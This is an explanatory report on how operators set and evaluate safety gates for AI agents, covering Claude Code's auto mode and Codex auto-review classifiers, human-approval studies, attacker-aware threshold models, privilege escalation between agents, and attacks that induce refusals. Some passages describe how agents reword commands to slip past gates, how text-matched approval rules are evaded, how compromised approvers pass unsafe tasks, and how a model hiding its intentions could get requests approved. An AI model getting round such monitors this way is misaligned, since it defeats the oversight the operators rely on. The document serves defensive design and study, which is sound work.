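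In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to the action. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every attempt made the results worse overall.

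The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because an agent could argue persuasively for a bad action. It also removes the text returned by tools because injected instructions arrive there. Including both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. The classifier missed the fewest when it saw only the commands, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

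Without the tool results, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up an ID or invented it, for example when a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it is now the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Anthropic has also moved the classifier from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 and, since March, has added rules and context, so the error rates above may be out of date.

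### Forbidding a few actions outright

For most dangerous actions, the user can override a block in auto mode by clearly consenting. The user has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous. For a force-push, that means naming the branch to overwrite, since "You can force-push" isn't specific enough.

Some rules are hard denies, which neither the user's consent nor an exception can override. The built-in one blocks sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Misjudged consent caused most of the misses Anthropic examined, and a hard deny removes that judgment. It would also suit the phishing exercise above, where the dangerous instruction came from the user.

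A hard deny sets the cost rule's threshold to zero for one kind of action. This makes sense if the action is rarely legitimate, or if a person can easily do it by hand when it is. The office assistant could have a hard deny on sending passwords outside the company, but the infrastructure agent can't have one on deleting servers because that is part of its job.

Companies should use hard denies for limits that employees mustn't change. Anthropic warns that an employee can override the company's ordinary block rules by adding a personal exception. A deny rule in the permission system, which takes effect before the classifier runs, is even firmer.

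Anthropic's default rules would stop much of the infrastructure agent's legitimate work. They block the agent from deploying to production, removing machines from a cluster or tearing down infrastructure, unless the user asks for the specific action or the operator adds an exception. An operator who kept the defaults would get a much higher false-positive rate than the published 0.4%, because Anthropic measured that rate on its own employees' work.

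### What a flag triggers

The responses to a flag range from mild to severe:

- **Warn the agent.** Claude Code scans the text that tools return, and if it looks like an injection, adds a warning before the agent reads it. The task continues.
- **Refuse, and let the agent try another way.** The agent gets the reason for the block and can look for a safer route.
- **Ask a person.** The action waits for approval.
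- **Stop the task.** A person has to finish or restart it.

A milder response makes a wrong block cheaper, so the gate can use it at a lower probability of harm. But it may also prevent less damage. If a response costs C_response when the action is legitimate and prevents a share s of the damage when it is harmful, it is better than doing nothing when

p ≥ C_response / (C_response + s × C_miss)

This is the earlier rule with the benefit reduced to what the response actually prevents. The table applies it to the office assistant, where a missed attack costs $5,000. (The other numbers are invented.)

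| Response | Cost if the action is legitimate | Damage prevented if it is harmful | Cheapest when the chance of harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | $0 | 0% | Below 0.007% |
| Warn the agent | $0.10 | 30% | 0.007% to 0.03% |
| Refuse, and let the agent try another way | $1 | 90% | 0.03% to 3.7% |
| Ask the user | $5 | 50% | Never |
| Stop the task | $20 | 100% | Above 3.7% |

With a $5 block as the only response, the threshold was 0.1%, but now the gate starts to act at 0.007%. Asking the user is never the best choice here because it costs more than a refusal and prevents less. If the user caught 99% of harmful requests instead of 50%, asking would be cheapest between about 0.9% and 23%.

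Few gates can measure such small probabilities directly, but auto mode's two stages allow a rough estimate. At the office assistant's base rate of 1 in 10,000, an action that only the first stage flags has about a 0.013% chance of being harmful, so a warning has the lowest expected loss. If both stages flag the action, the chance is about 2%, and the gate should refuse it.

Letting the agent try again gives a harmful plan several chances to pass. With a 17% miss rate and independent errors, the chance that at least one attempt gets through would be 43% for three attempts and 98% for 20. Similar attempts will often get the same result from the gate, so the real figures are probably lower, but an agent that keeps rewording a command could approach them.

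Auto mode therefore goes back to asking the user about each action after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If wrong blocks were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 16 million tries. When it happens during legitimate work, it is usually because the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. Describing those systems in the settings fixes this without changing the threshold.

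Under the March design, Claude Code ended the process at these limits if no user was present. Anthropic says it now blocks the action and lets the agent continue. One misjudged action no longer ends an overnight run, but nothing stops an agent that keeps trying. Anyone who runs the infrastructure agent unattended should add a limit that ends the run.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's equivalent relies more on the sandbox. Codex can work freely inside it, and a second agent reviews requests to go beyond it. Without the reviewer, all 720 requests in the snapshot would have gone to the user. The reviewer denied only the 7 described earlier, and Codex found another way to continue after 4 of those, so the user had three questions to answer out of 10,000 actions. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and note that the proportions depend on the operator's sandbox setup.

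In separate tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and denied 0.9% of real requests that users had approved. Those denials were about 0.07% of all actions, including those inside the sandbox. Some of them may have been correct, since users approve many requests without reading them.

These figures don't show whether Codex's gate is better than Claude Code's. Codex's 9.7% miss rate comes from synthetic cases and auto mode's 17% from real ones, which may be harder. The false-positive rates come from different companies' work, and the two gates exempt different actions from checks.

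The designs also differ in what the reviewer receives. Codex's reviewer gets the agent's visible messages and tool results, so it can trace where a job number came from. But this also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written.

Codex's instructions forbid the agent from working around a denial to reach the same result. Auto-review ends the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. A user can override a denial, but the override covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it. This limits the damage from a careless approval, which in other systems can become a permanent rule.

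Auto-review doesn't examine what happens inside the sandbox, so an agent could still ruin the files it has permission to edit. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that auto-review won't reliably stop a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless.

### Asking a person

Human approval, which seems the natural safeguard for an agent with high privilege, stopped far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did in a test by Anthropic. The 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

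| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands, and testers rejected only 6 of them, or about 5%. Adding this kind of human review to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The 13.6% may not hold for a company's own engineers. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad approval. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and may have concentrated on finishing the coding task. Anthropic also published the study in its announcement that auto mode would become the default. The announcement doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a gate that blocked every command would also catch every unsafe one.

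Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids an artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor performance. They rejected only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so showing people fewer prompts won't be enough.

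The prompts themselves may be part of the problem, because they usually show a command without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of its 290 reports of damaged files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. A better prompt would show the engineer a command's effect, such as deleting 40,000 customer records when the last backup is nine hours old.

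The reviewer also needs to understand the action. Anthropic relies on a fixed boundary for Claude Cowork because most office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands.

Despite these results, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. It also concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully. This advice is compatible with the study, which measured people clicking through many routine prompts, not an engineer examining one important change. None of these studies measured how well such an engineer does. The higher rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests that people review more carefully when they see a whole change at once.

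In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modelled a reviewer who gets tired. In one version, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending this reviewer all 125 test actions let through 57% of the dangerous ones, compared with 42% when only the riskiest 64% of actions were sent.

Reviewer fatigue is an assumption of the model, so the results aren't evidence that reviewers tire. The best share of actions to send to reviewers is high partly because 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, and it should be far smaller when only 1 in 100,000 actions is harmful.

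If an operator asked a person about every flagged action, nearly all the flags would be false. The example gate raises about 445 flags on the infrastructure agent for each attack it catches. At 1,000 actions a day, the reviewer would see about four flags a day and one real attack every 111 days, and would probably get used to approving flagged actions.

It is better to require approval every time for a few rare, irreversible actions, such as deleting a production database. Claude Code's "ask" rules force a prompt even in auto mode, but they match the text of the command, so a rule for "git push" misses the same command with an option inserted before "push". The operator should also enforce the most important approvals in the database or cloud account, where rewording the command makes no difference.

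### Matching the response to the consequence

*CASEL* chooses a response based on the probability and consequence of an error and whether anyone can undo the action. It can call for a second check of any action and try a reversible one in a sandbox first. It can send irreversible commitments to a person, since a sandbox trial doesn't help with those.

The test simulated tasks of 20 actions each. About 58% of the actions only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. All the methods below except the one in the first row had the same computing budget.

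| Method | Tasks with a serious harmful error | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0% |
| Strongest responses for the likeliest errors | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| *CASEL* | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| Strongest responses for the highest probability × consequence | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| *CASEL* with only the second check available | 15.5% | 0% |

Taking the consequence into account roughly halves serious harm. The simpler method of multiplying probability by consequence does slightly better than *CASEL* but sends 45% more actions to a person. An operator with enough attentive reviewers could reasonably use the simpler method.

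The simulation assumes that a second check removes 58% of errors, a sandbox trial 85%, and human approval 96%. The testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, so 96% looks very optimistic for ordinary prompts. Halving the effectiveness of every response in the simulation raised the rate of serious harm under *CASEL* from 7.0% to 21.0%, which was still lower than the 24.3% from ranking actions by the probability of error alone.

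*CASEL* also sends 8.7% of actions to a person, or about 17 approvals in a 200-action task. The simulation doesn't include fatigue, but a real reviewer would probably tire of this quickly.

Limiting a task's total estimated risk raised serious harm to 11.8% with the same amount of computing. Once a task reached its limit, even low-risk actions triggered strong responses, which used computing that riskier actions needed. The running totals suggested earlier for payments and deletions differ from this limit because each counts one specific kind of damage that an attacker could split into small steps.

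### Checks and responses for the three agents

The table combines these choices with the earlier cost estimates. Allowing a flagged action had the lower estimated cost for the support agent and for rollbacks during an outage, so the support agent has no gate and a flagged rollback only alerts an engineer. The infrastructure agent has three rows because its actions need different responses to a flag.

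| Agent and situation | Removed or forbidden | Runs without a check | Checked | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Access to anything except public help pages | Searches and answers | Nothing | No gate; staff read a sample of conversations |
| Office assistant | Requests to the infrastructure agent; sending passwords outside the company | Reading mail, writing drafts | Sending messages and files | Warn if only the fast check flags it; refuse and allow a retry if both do; stop after three refusals in a row |
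| Infrastructure agent, ordinary work | Changing its own permissions; switching off logs | Reading logs | Deployments, deleting servers | Refuse and allow a retry; stop and call an engineer after three refusals in a row |
| Infrastructure agent, deleting a production database | Standing permission to delete | Nothing | Every deletion | An engineer reviews every deletion, flagged or not, and grants permission for that one; the cloud provider keeps the data for 48 hours |
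| Infrastructure agent, rollback during an outage | Versions with known security holes | Nothing | Every rollback | Allow it and alert an engineer |

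## Setting thresholds when attackers choose which agent to attack

The cost rule assumes each agent's base rate is fixed. An attacker who can choose between agents changes those rates, because the attacker may respond to a stricter gate on one agent by targeting another. Thresholds that are right for each agent separately can then be wrong for the company as a whole. The problem is worse if agents pass requests to each other, since an attacker can reach a powerful agent through a weak one.

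### Where an attacker would go

For an attacker who wants to do the most damage, the value of attacking an agent is the gate's miss rate times the damage from a missed attack. Suppose the office assistant and the infrastructure agent both have a gate with a 17% miss rate, like auto mode's for overeager actions. The expected damage is 17% × $5,000 = $850 for an attack on the assistant and 17% × $300,000 = $51,000 for one on the infrastructure agent. To make the infrastructure agent no more attractive than the assistant, the operator would have to cut the miss rate of that agent's gate to $850 / $300,000, or about 0.28%.

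None of the example gate's three settings gets close to that, but the best setting still changes if attackers switch agents. There, the office assistant faced 100 attacks per million actions and the infrastructure agent faced 10, and the medium setting was cheapest for both. Now suppose the people behind the 100 attacks can also reach the infrastructure agent, and they all switch to it.

| Infrastructure agent's gate | Total cost with 10 attacks | Total cost with 110 attacks |
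|---|---|---|
| Medium (10% miss rate) | $420,000 | $3,420,000 |
| Strict (3% miss rate) | $990,000 | $1,890,000 |

An operator who relied on the old base rate would keep the medium setting and lose an extra $1.5 million.

An attack on the infrastructure agent is worth $9,000 even at the strict setting, while one on an assistant with no gate is worth $5,000, so no combination of these settings would make the assistant the better target. Setting thresholds jointly matters more for agents that can do similar amounts of damage. If the finance team's assistant can do four times as much damage as the sales team's, the two are equally attractive to attackers when the finance assistant's miss rate is a quarter as high, for example 2.5% against 10%.

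Reducing the damage works as well as reducing misses. If delayed deletion cut the infrastructure agent's worst outcome from $2.1 million to $120,000, the average missed attack would cost $102,000, and a miss rate of 0.83% would be low enough to match the assistant.

### Separate thresholds for e-mail users

In *Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks* (2015), Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos studied the same problem for malicious e-mails aimed at particular people. In their model, an organisation can set a different e-mail filter threshold for each user.

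The model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. The organisation first chooses a miss rate for each user. The filter's measured trade-off curve gives the false-positive rate for each miss rate. The attacker then targets up to A users. The model limits the number because a large batch of similar e-mails would probably raise an alarm.

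The organisation's loss is

Σ fᵤLᵤ (targeted users) + Σ [fᵤNᵤ + FP(fᵤ)Cᵤ] (all users)

For user u, fᵤ is the miss rate and FP(fᵤ) is the corresponding false-positive rate. Lᵤ is the expected damage from missed targeted attacks, Nᵤ is the damage from missed ordinary spam and mass phishing, and Cᵤ is the loss from blocking legitimate mail. Lᵤ includes the chance that the user falls for the e-mail, which the organisation can measure by sending harmless test messages.

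The attacker's best choice is simply the A users with the highest fᵤLᵤ. The organisation's best strategy depends on a single level of expected damage, Λ (lambda):

- Users who can do little damage get the threshold that suits mass e-mail. Their fᵤLᵤ stays below Λ anyway, so the attacker ignores them.
- Users who can do a lot of damage get the threshold that would be best if an attack on them were certain. Their fᵤLᵤ is still above Λ, and the attacker targets them.
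- Everyone else gets a miss rate of Λ/Lᵤ, which makes them all equally attractive. A user who can do twice the damage gets half the miss rate.

For a user in the last group, a stricter filter would block more legitimate mail and only send the attacker to someone else, while a looser one would attract the attacker. The infrastructure agent is more like the high-damage users, so the operator should expect attacks on it and set its gate to handle them, rather than try to make it as unattractive a target as the assistant.

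Laszka and colleagues tested the method on 4,601 e-mails from the UCI Machine Learning Repository and 13,500 from the energy company Enron. They trained a simple classifier on each collection to get realistic trade-off curves, then invented 31 users, the most dangerous of whom could do 11 times as much damage as the least dangerous. They compared the method with two versions of a single threshold for all users. They set one assuming that the attacker picks users at random, and the other assuming that the attacker picks those who can do the most damage.

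The separate thresholds gave a lower loss on both datasets and for every number of targets tested, and the relative improvement was larger on the Enron data. The paper shows the reduction only in charts, without a percentage. A lower loss was nearly guaranteed, because the method could have chosen the same threshold for everyone if that had been best. Neither baseline personalised the thresholds without anticipating the attacker, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from anticipating the attacker.

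Laszka, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared joint and separate threshold-setting for computers with intrusion detectors. In their model, an attacker can hit several computers at once but goes unnoticed only if every detector misses the attack. Thresholds set jointly did better than thresholds optimised for one computer at a time. They also did better than the best threshold shared by all detectors, which cost at least 8% more in an example with three computers and at least 18% more in one with 18 sensors on a water network. These gains are small compared with a factor-of-three error in the cost estimates, so an operator should improve the estimates before optimising thresholds jointly.

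### Attackers who keep trying

*Optimizing Personalized Email Filtering Thresholds to Mitigate Sequential Spear Phishing Attacks* (Zhao, An and Kiekintveld, 2016) models an attacker who e-mails one user at a time. Each attempt uses some of the attacker's resources. After each one, the attacker learns whether the message arrived and whether it worked, then tries again, moves on to another user or gives up. Several users may have access to the same password, so the attacker needs to fool only one of them.

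In the version with one password, the attacker goes after a user only if

miss rate × chance that the user gives access × value of the password > cost of an attempt

An attacker can keep resending a blocked e-mail until one gets through. The filter therefore helps only when getting through would take too many attempts for the attack to be worth starting.

Shared access also weakens protection that covers only some users. Suppose each of two users has a 20% chance of giving up the shared password after receiving an attacker's e-mail. The attacker's chance of getting it is 36%, and a filter strict enough to deter attacks on one user reduces this only to 20%, because the attacker can still e-mail the other.

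Deterring attacks on agents this way would take extremely low miss rates. If an attempt costs $10, a success is worth $5,000 to the attacker, and the agent obeys every injection that gets through, the miss rate has to be below 0.2%. If a success is worth $300,000, the limit falls to about 0.003%. Limiting the number of attempts is more practical, for example by quarantining a sender's mail after one flagged message. In Zhao and colleagues' model, a user who spots an attack never falls for a later one, but an agent that starts each session afresh may not remember the last attempt.

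Their thresholds did better in simulations than both a single threshold and the 2015 method. When a targeted attack was more likely than not, the 2015 method did worse than the single threshold in the one-password version. Personalised thresholds can therefore be worse than a single one if they are based on wrong assumptions about how attackers behave. The simulations used randomly generated costs and users, so they don't show how often this would happen in a real company.

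### When each team sets its own threshold

Laszka, Lou and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Multi-Defender Strategic Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks*, studied what happens if users set their thresholds independently and in their own interest. This could easily go wrong, because a user who becomes stricter may push the attacker towards the others.

If the users and the attacker all choose at the same time, there is always exactly one stable outcome, meaning one where nobody gains by changing only their own choice. It is also the best outcome for the users as a group. If the users commit first, a stable outcome may not exist, but when it does, it is again unique and best for the group.

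Departments with separate agents might therefore manage without a central authority, but this probably doesn't hold for agents that can instruct each other. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) draws on work by Kunreuther and Heal on linked systems, where one party's weak protection raises its neighbours' risk and everyone invests too little in protection. If the sales department loosens its assistant's gate and the IT department bears the cost of the resulting outage, sales has little reason to be careful, so someone responsible for both agents should set the thresholds.

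### Assumptions that may fail

All these models except possibly the simultaneous one assume that the attacker knows the thresholds. That is often realistic, because an attacker can buy the same agent product and test attacks on it. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025), which uses a similar game, argues that assuming this is also safer. Overestimating the attacker may make the defence less efficient, but the damage won't exceed what the model predicts, whereas underestimating the attacker can be disastrous. The assumption hardly matters for the office assistant and the infrastructure agent, because the infrastructure agent is the better target at every setting.

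The models also assume that the operator knows how much damage an attack on each agent would do. Zhao and colleagues' method still did better than the alternatives when estimates of attack costs or users' susceptibility were off by up to 10%, but estimates for agents will often be much less accurate. If the ratio of the two agents' damage is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, the 0.28% target could be from 0.09% to 0.85%.

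Attackers may not choose the attack that would harm the operator most. A thief gains nothing from deleting a production database, but could profit from a fraudulent payment made through the office assistant. The operator should use the attacker's likely gain to predict where attacks will go, and its own losses to decide how much to spend on stopping them.

Finally, a stricter gate on one agent diverts attacks to the others only if attackers have to choose which agent to attack. If automated attacks take so little effort that attackers can try every agent, the operator can go back to applying the cost rule to each agent separately. Attackers also have to be able to reach the agent they prefer. The infrastructure agent doesn't read strangers' mail, but this protects it only as long as no other agent can pass it requests.

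### Privilege gained through other agents

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy if someone gets it to use a permission that they lack themselves. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the original example, a compiler that could write to a protected folder to save usage statistics. A user named the billing file in that folder as the place to save debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file.

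*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates the same thing with AI agents in a home. A search agent with no access to the front door got the smart-lock agent to unlock it. The search agent can be malicious from the start or pick up the instruction through prompt injection.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a business example. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent forwards the instruction to a finance agent without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment service cannot detect that the user never authorised the payment.

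Now suppose the office assistant can pass requests to the infrastructure agent, which carries them out unchecked. A missed attack on the assistant can then cost $305,000 instead of $5,000. At a 17% miss rate, an attack on the assistant is worth about $52,000, slightly more than a direct attack on the infrastructure agent. A stranger can also launch it with an e-mail. The assistant's threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.0016%.

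The assistant can now send only one more kind of message than before, but its privilege level is at least as high as the infrastructure agent's. An operator should therefore rate an agent by every action it can trigger, including through agents several steps away.

### Checking requests between agents

The operator can limit the strict gate to the requests that pass to a more powerful agent.

The table uses the example gate's settings again and gives costs per million actions by the assistant. Suppose 1 in 100 of those actions is a request to the infrastructure agent, and each of the 100 attacks per million actions attempts one harmful action by e-mail and one harmful request to that agent. The infrastructure agent has its own gate, which misses 10% of the harmful requests that reach it.

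| Assistant's setup | Wrong blocks | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requests allowed, medium gate | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Requests allowed, medium gate | $20,000 | $350,000 | $370,000 |
| Requests allowed, strict gate on everything | $150,000 | $105,000 | $255,000 |
| Requests allowed, strict gate on requests only | $21,000 | $140,000 | $161,000 |

If the assistant needs to make requests, checking them strictly is the cheapest way to allow them. This still costs $91,000 more than forbidding requests, so the operator should allow them only if they save at least $91,000 worth of work.

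The calculation assumes that the two gates make independent errors. If both use the same model, they may miss the same attacks. In the worst case, every harmful request that got past the assistant's gate would also get past the infrastructure agent's, and the damage in the last row would rise from $140,000 to $950,000. Using a different model or fixed rules for one of the gates makes shared misses less likely.

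*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) recommends two controls for this problem. An agent that delegates a task should pass on only the permissions the task needs, and the system should recheck authorisation at every privileged action. A request from another agent doesn't prove that the user authorised it. Language models are particularly vulnerable to unauthorised requests because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind an instruction.

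Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested a system in which one agent researched a task, a second approved or rejected it, and a third carried it out. When they replaced the second agent with a compromised version that approved everything, all of the unsafe tasks went through. None of them went through when the third agent also checked each action against a written policy.

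Signed approvals alone gave no protection in this test, because the attacker had the signing key. A signature shows where an approval came from but not whether the action is allowed.

The policy agreed with the researchers' own labels on all 60 test tasks, so the perfect result shows that the check enforces its policy, but not that a company could write one this accurate. A written policy for the infrastructure agent could at least block requests that the office assistant never needs to make, such as deleting a database, and leave the rest to the gate.

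Safin and colleagues also left the approving agent intact and planted a fake approval in a document. The agent approved no unsafe tasks, but the fake approval led it to reject 49% of the legitimate ones. Adding a model that removed such claims before the agent read them cut the rejection rate to 7%. The agent then approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy check stopped all of those. The fake approvals were blatant, and subtler ones would probably be harder to remove.

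## Attacks that make the gate block legitimate work

An induced false positive is a wrong block that an attacker causes to stop legitimate work. In the test with the fake approval, the planted text got no unsafe task past the approving agent, but it made the agent reject about half of the legitimate ones, which would be enough for some attackers. Since the attacker doesn't need to get anything harmful through the gate, a lower miss rate doesn't protect against this attack, and a stricter gate usually makes it easier.

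An attacker can also overload a gate so that its decisions arrive too late. More computing capacity helps against overload, but not against attacks that make the gate decide wrongly. The two attacks have the same effect only if the system blocks every action whose check times out.

### Lockouts, allergy attacks and a poisoned spam filter

Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords to stop people from guessing. Anyone who knows the username can lock the owner out by entering wrong passwords. A lock that expires after a few minutes does less harm, but it gives someone trying to guess the password more attempts.

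Intrusion prevention systems that write their own signatures can have a similar weakness. Some watch for traffic that looks like a new computer worm, extract a pattern from it and block whatever matches. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) demonstrated that an attacker can manipulate such a system into blocking the traffic it is supposed to protect. One defence is to discard any new signature that matches a sample of normal traffic. Chung and Mok (2007) argued that this fails under common conditions, and devised two attacks that get past it. One general problem is that a sample can't include legitimate traffic that doesn't exist yet.

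In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from the mail its users receive. The attacker sent spam full of words that are common in legitimate mail, and the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. When the attacker's messages made up 1% of the 10,000 used for training, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would gain nothing from using it.

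A targeted version aims at one message the attacker expects, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. In a test with 20 target messages and 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed the filter's classification 60% of the time.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that measures how much each new message would damage the filter's accuracy before the filter learns from it. The defence caught every message from the broad attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It couldn't detect the targeted attack, because the damage appears only when the target message arrives.

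They expected many victims of the broad attack to switch the filter off, which would let ordinary spam through as well. An attacker can therefore start a normal attack by causing the filter to block legitimate mail. The same could happen to an agent's gate if users can disable it.

If an operator automatically retrains a gate on the actions it flags, or has it write new rules from them, an attacker can poison it this way. A gate that never learns avoids that risk, but an attacker can still influence it through the text it reads.

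### Text that triggers a safeguard

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tried to make safeguards reject ordinary requests, such as maths problems and programming questions. Their targets included Llama Guard, a family of downloadable models that classify text as safe or unsafe, and chat models that refuse requests themselves. In most tests, the attacker added a short text to the template that the user's software wraps around every request. In others, the attacker corrupted the data used to fine-tune the model.

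| What the attacker can do | Target | Ordinary requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the safeguard's internal parameters | Llama Guard 3 | 84–99% |
| Only send requests and read the answers | Llama Guard 3 | 51–87% |
| Only send requests and read the answers | GPT-4o | 12–16% |
| Reuse text developed on Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o | 0.7% |
| Corrupt the fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 | 57% |
| Corrupt the fine-tuning data and add a trigger phrase to requests | GPT-3.5 | 78% |

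The ranges depend on where the text is added in the request. The added text averaged about 40 characters or fewer and didn't have to be obviously harmful.

If an operator uses a downloadable gate, attackers can practise on an exact copy. Upgrading may not help, since Llama Guard 3 was easier to trigger than the original Llama Guard. It is unclear why GPT-4o is resistant to these attacks. Zhang and colleagues credit reasoning, but GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model.

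They also tried two defences designed for the opposite attack, which tries to get harmful requests accepted. One randomly alters the text, and the other adds a protective prompt. Both made the attack less successful, but even with no attack under way, the safeguard then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly rejected more than 10% of ordinary ones.

These are old models, and an attacker needs considerable access to change a user's prompt template, for example through a flaw in the user's software, whereas anyone with an e-mail address can get text into the office assistant's inbox. But the attack worked less well on long requests, and an agent's history is usually long, so the percentages probably overstate what a stranger could do to a gate by e-mail.

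### Documents that make a model refuse

A retrieval system looks up documents related to a question and gives both to a language model. If outsiders can add documents, they can try to make the model refuse to answer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, blocked answers to legitimate questions by planting one document per question, without access to the target system. They developed each document on their own system until the model there refused to answer, then moved it to the target. The document makes an innocent question look risky to answer, for example by inventing a legal restriction, and contains no instructions. Across three sets of questions, the nine models tested failed to answer between 46% and 94.5% of the questions they had answered without the attack.

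The documents also worked on models they weren't developed on, presumably because developers train their models to refuse similar things. Documents developed on the small model Llama-3-8B stopped GPT-5.2 from answering 83% of the questions in one set.

Li and colleagues tested six defences on GPT-5.2, and none worked well on all three sets of questions. A fake-news classifier cut the refusal rate from 76% to 54% on one set but barely changed it on another. Rewording the user's question cut it from 69% to 44% on one set and had almost no effect on the other two. A second check of each refusal changed little, because the documents had supplied plausible reasons to refuse. A prompt-injection detector didn't help much either, because the documents contained no instructions to detect.

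Older versions of the attack are much weaker on recent models. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) introduced a "blocker" document that stops a system from answering one question, but its most effective documents are easy to detect. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) planted obviously forbidden requests to trigger a refusal. When Li and colleagues repeated both attacks on GPT-5.2, the blocker documents stopped it from answering 20% to 25% of questions, and the forbidden requests stopped it from answering 2% to 6%. The forbidden requests had stopped Llama-3-8B about 70% of the time. Newer models seem to ignore crude attacks but still refuse when given a believable reason for caution.

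In Li and colleagues' experiments, the model itself refuses, without a separate gate. A language-model gate that reads the same document might react the same way, but the experiments don't measure that. The attacker also has to predict what the user will ask. This is easy for routine work such as summarising a supplier's invoice, so the office assistant is exposed. The support agent searches only the company's own help pages, so it is safe from this attack unless the company adds something like a customer forum. Documents used in the attack can also come from colleagues. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) describes how one shared document stopped the office assistant Copilot from answering questions about a company's sales.

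Attackers already plant text to make AI tools refuse work. The security company ESET found such text in a script from the hacking group UAC-0099, apparently meant to prevent analysis of the script. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes the same tactic in spyware and notes that conventional detection methods still work. If a company's software treats a refused scan as a clean one, the malware gets through. The software should therefore record a refusal as "not checked" and send the file to another tool.

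A test feature caused a simpler version of the problem. Anthropic published a string of characters that makes Claude refuse, so that developers could test how their software handles refusals. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a blog post, reports that someone put the string on a Wikipedia talk page that an agent read regularly, and every scheduled run ended when the agent fetched the page. According to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Anthropic had fixed this by May 2026.

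### Robots stopped by false alerts

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) simulates home robots that receive speech as text and use a language model to choose their next action. The attacker plays short safety warnings near the robot and needs a cheap speaker but no knowledge of the model. Again there is no separate gate, and the model decides to stop. The table shows how often the most effective warnings stopped the robot, from the least to the most affected of four models.

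| False warnings | Robot stops |
|---|---|
| One | 38–74% |
| The same one three times | 29–80% |
| Three different ones | 79–98% |

Different warnings probably work better because the models treat them as independent evidence of one emergency. This would make sense if the warnings came from separate sensors, but here they all came from the attacker.

Steinberg and Gal then tried to protect the robots by instructing the models to treat all audio as unreliable. This cut the average stop rate from 68% to 12%, but each of the four models then responded to fewer than 7% of real hazards. Some of this trade-off was unavoidable, because real and false warnings used the same words and the models had little other information to tell them apart.

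False warnings stopped the robot less often when it could check them. Across all the tests, a single false report of a fault inside the motor stopped the robot 10.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for a false report of a spill, which the camera could contradict. The infrastructure agent's gate could compare a warning in a log with the company's monitoring data, provided the attacker can't write to both.

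Counting only complete stops also understated the disruption. With the instruction to distrust audio, the model Qwen3-VL stopped in 10% of trials, but in another 88% it acknowledged the warning instead of continuing its task. Much of this disruption came from the instruction itself, since the total rate of 98% was only 31.5 percentage points higher than without an attack. An operator who measures only blocks could similarly miss an agent that keeps running but gets nothing done.

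### Slowing the gate down

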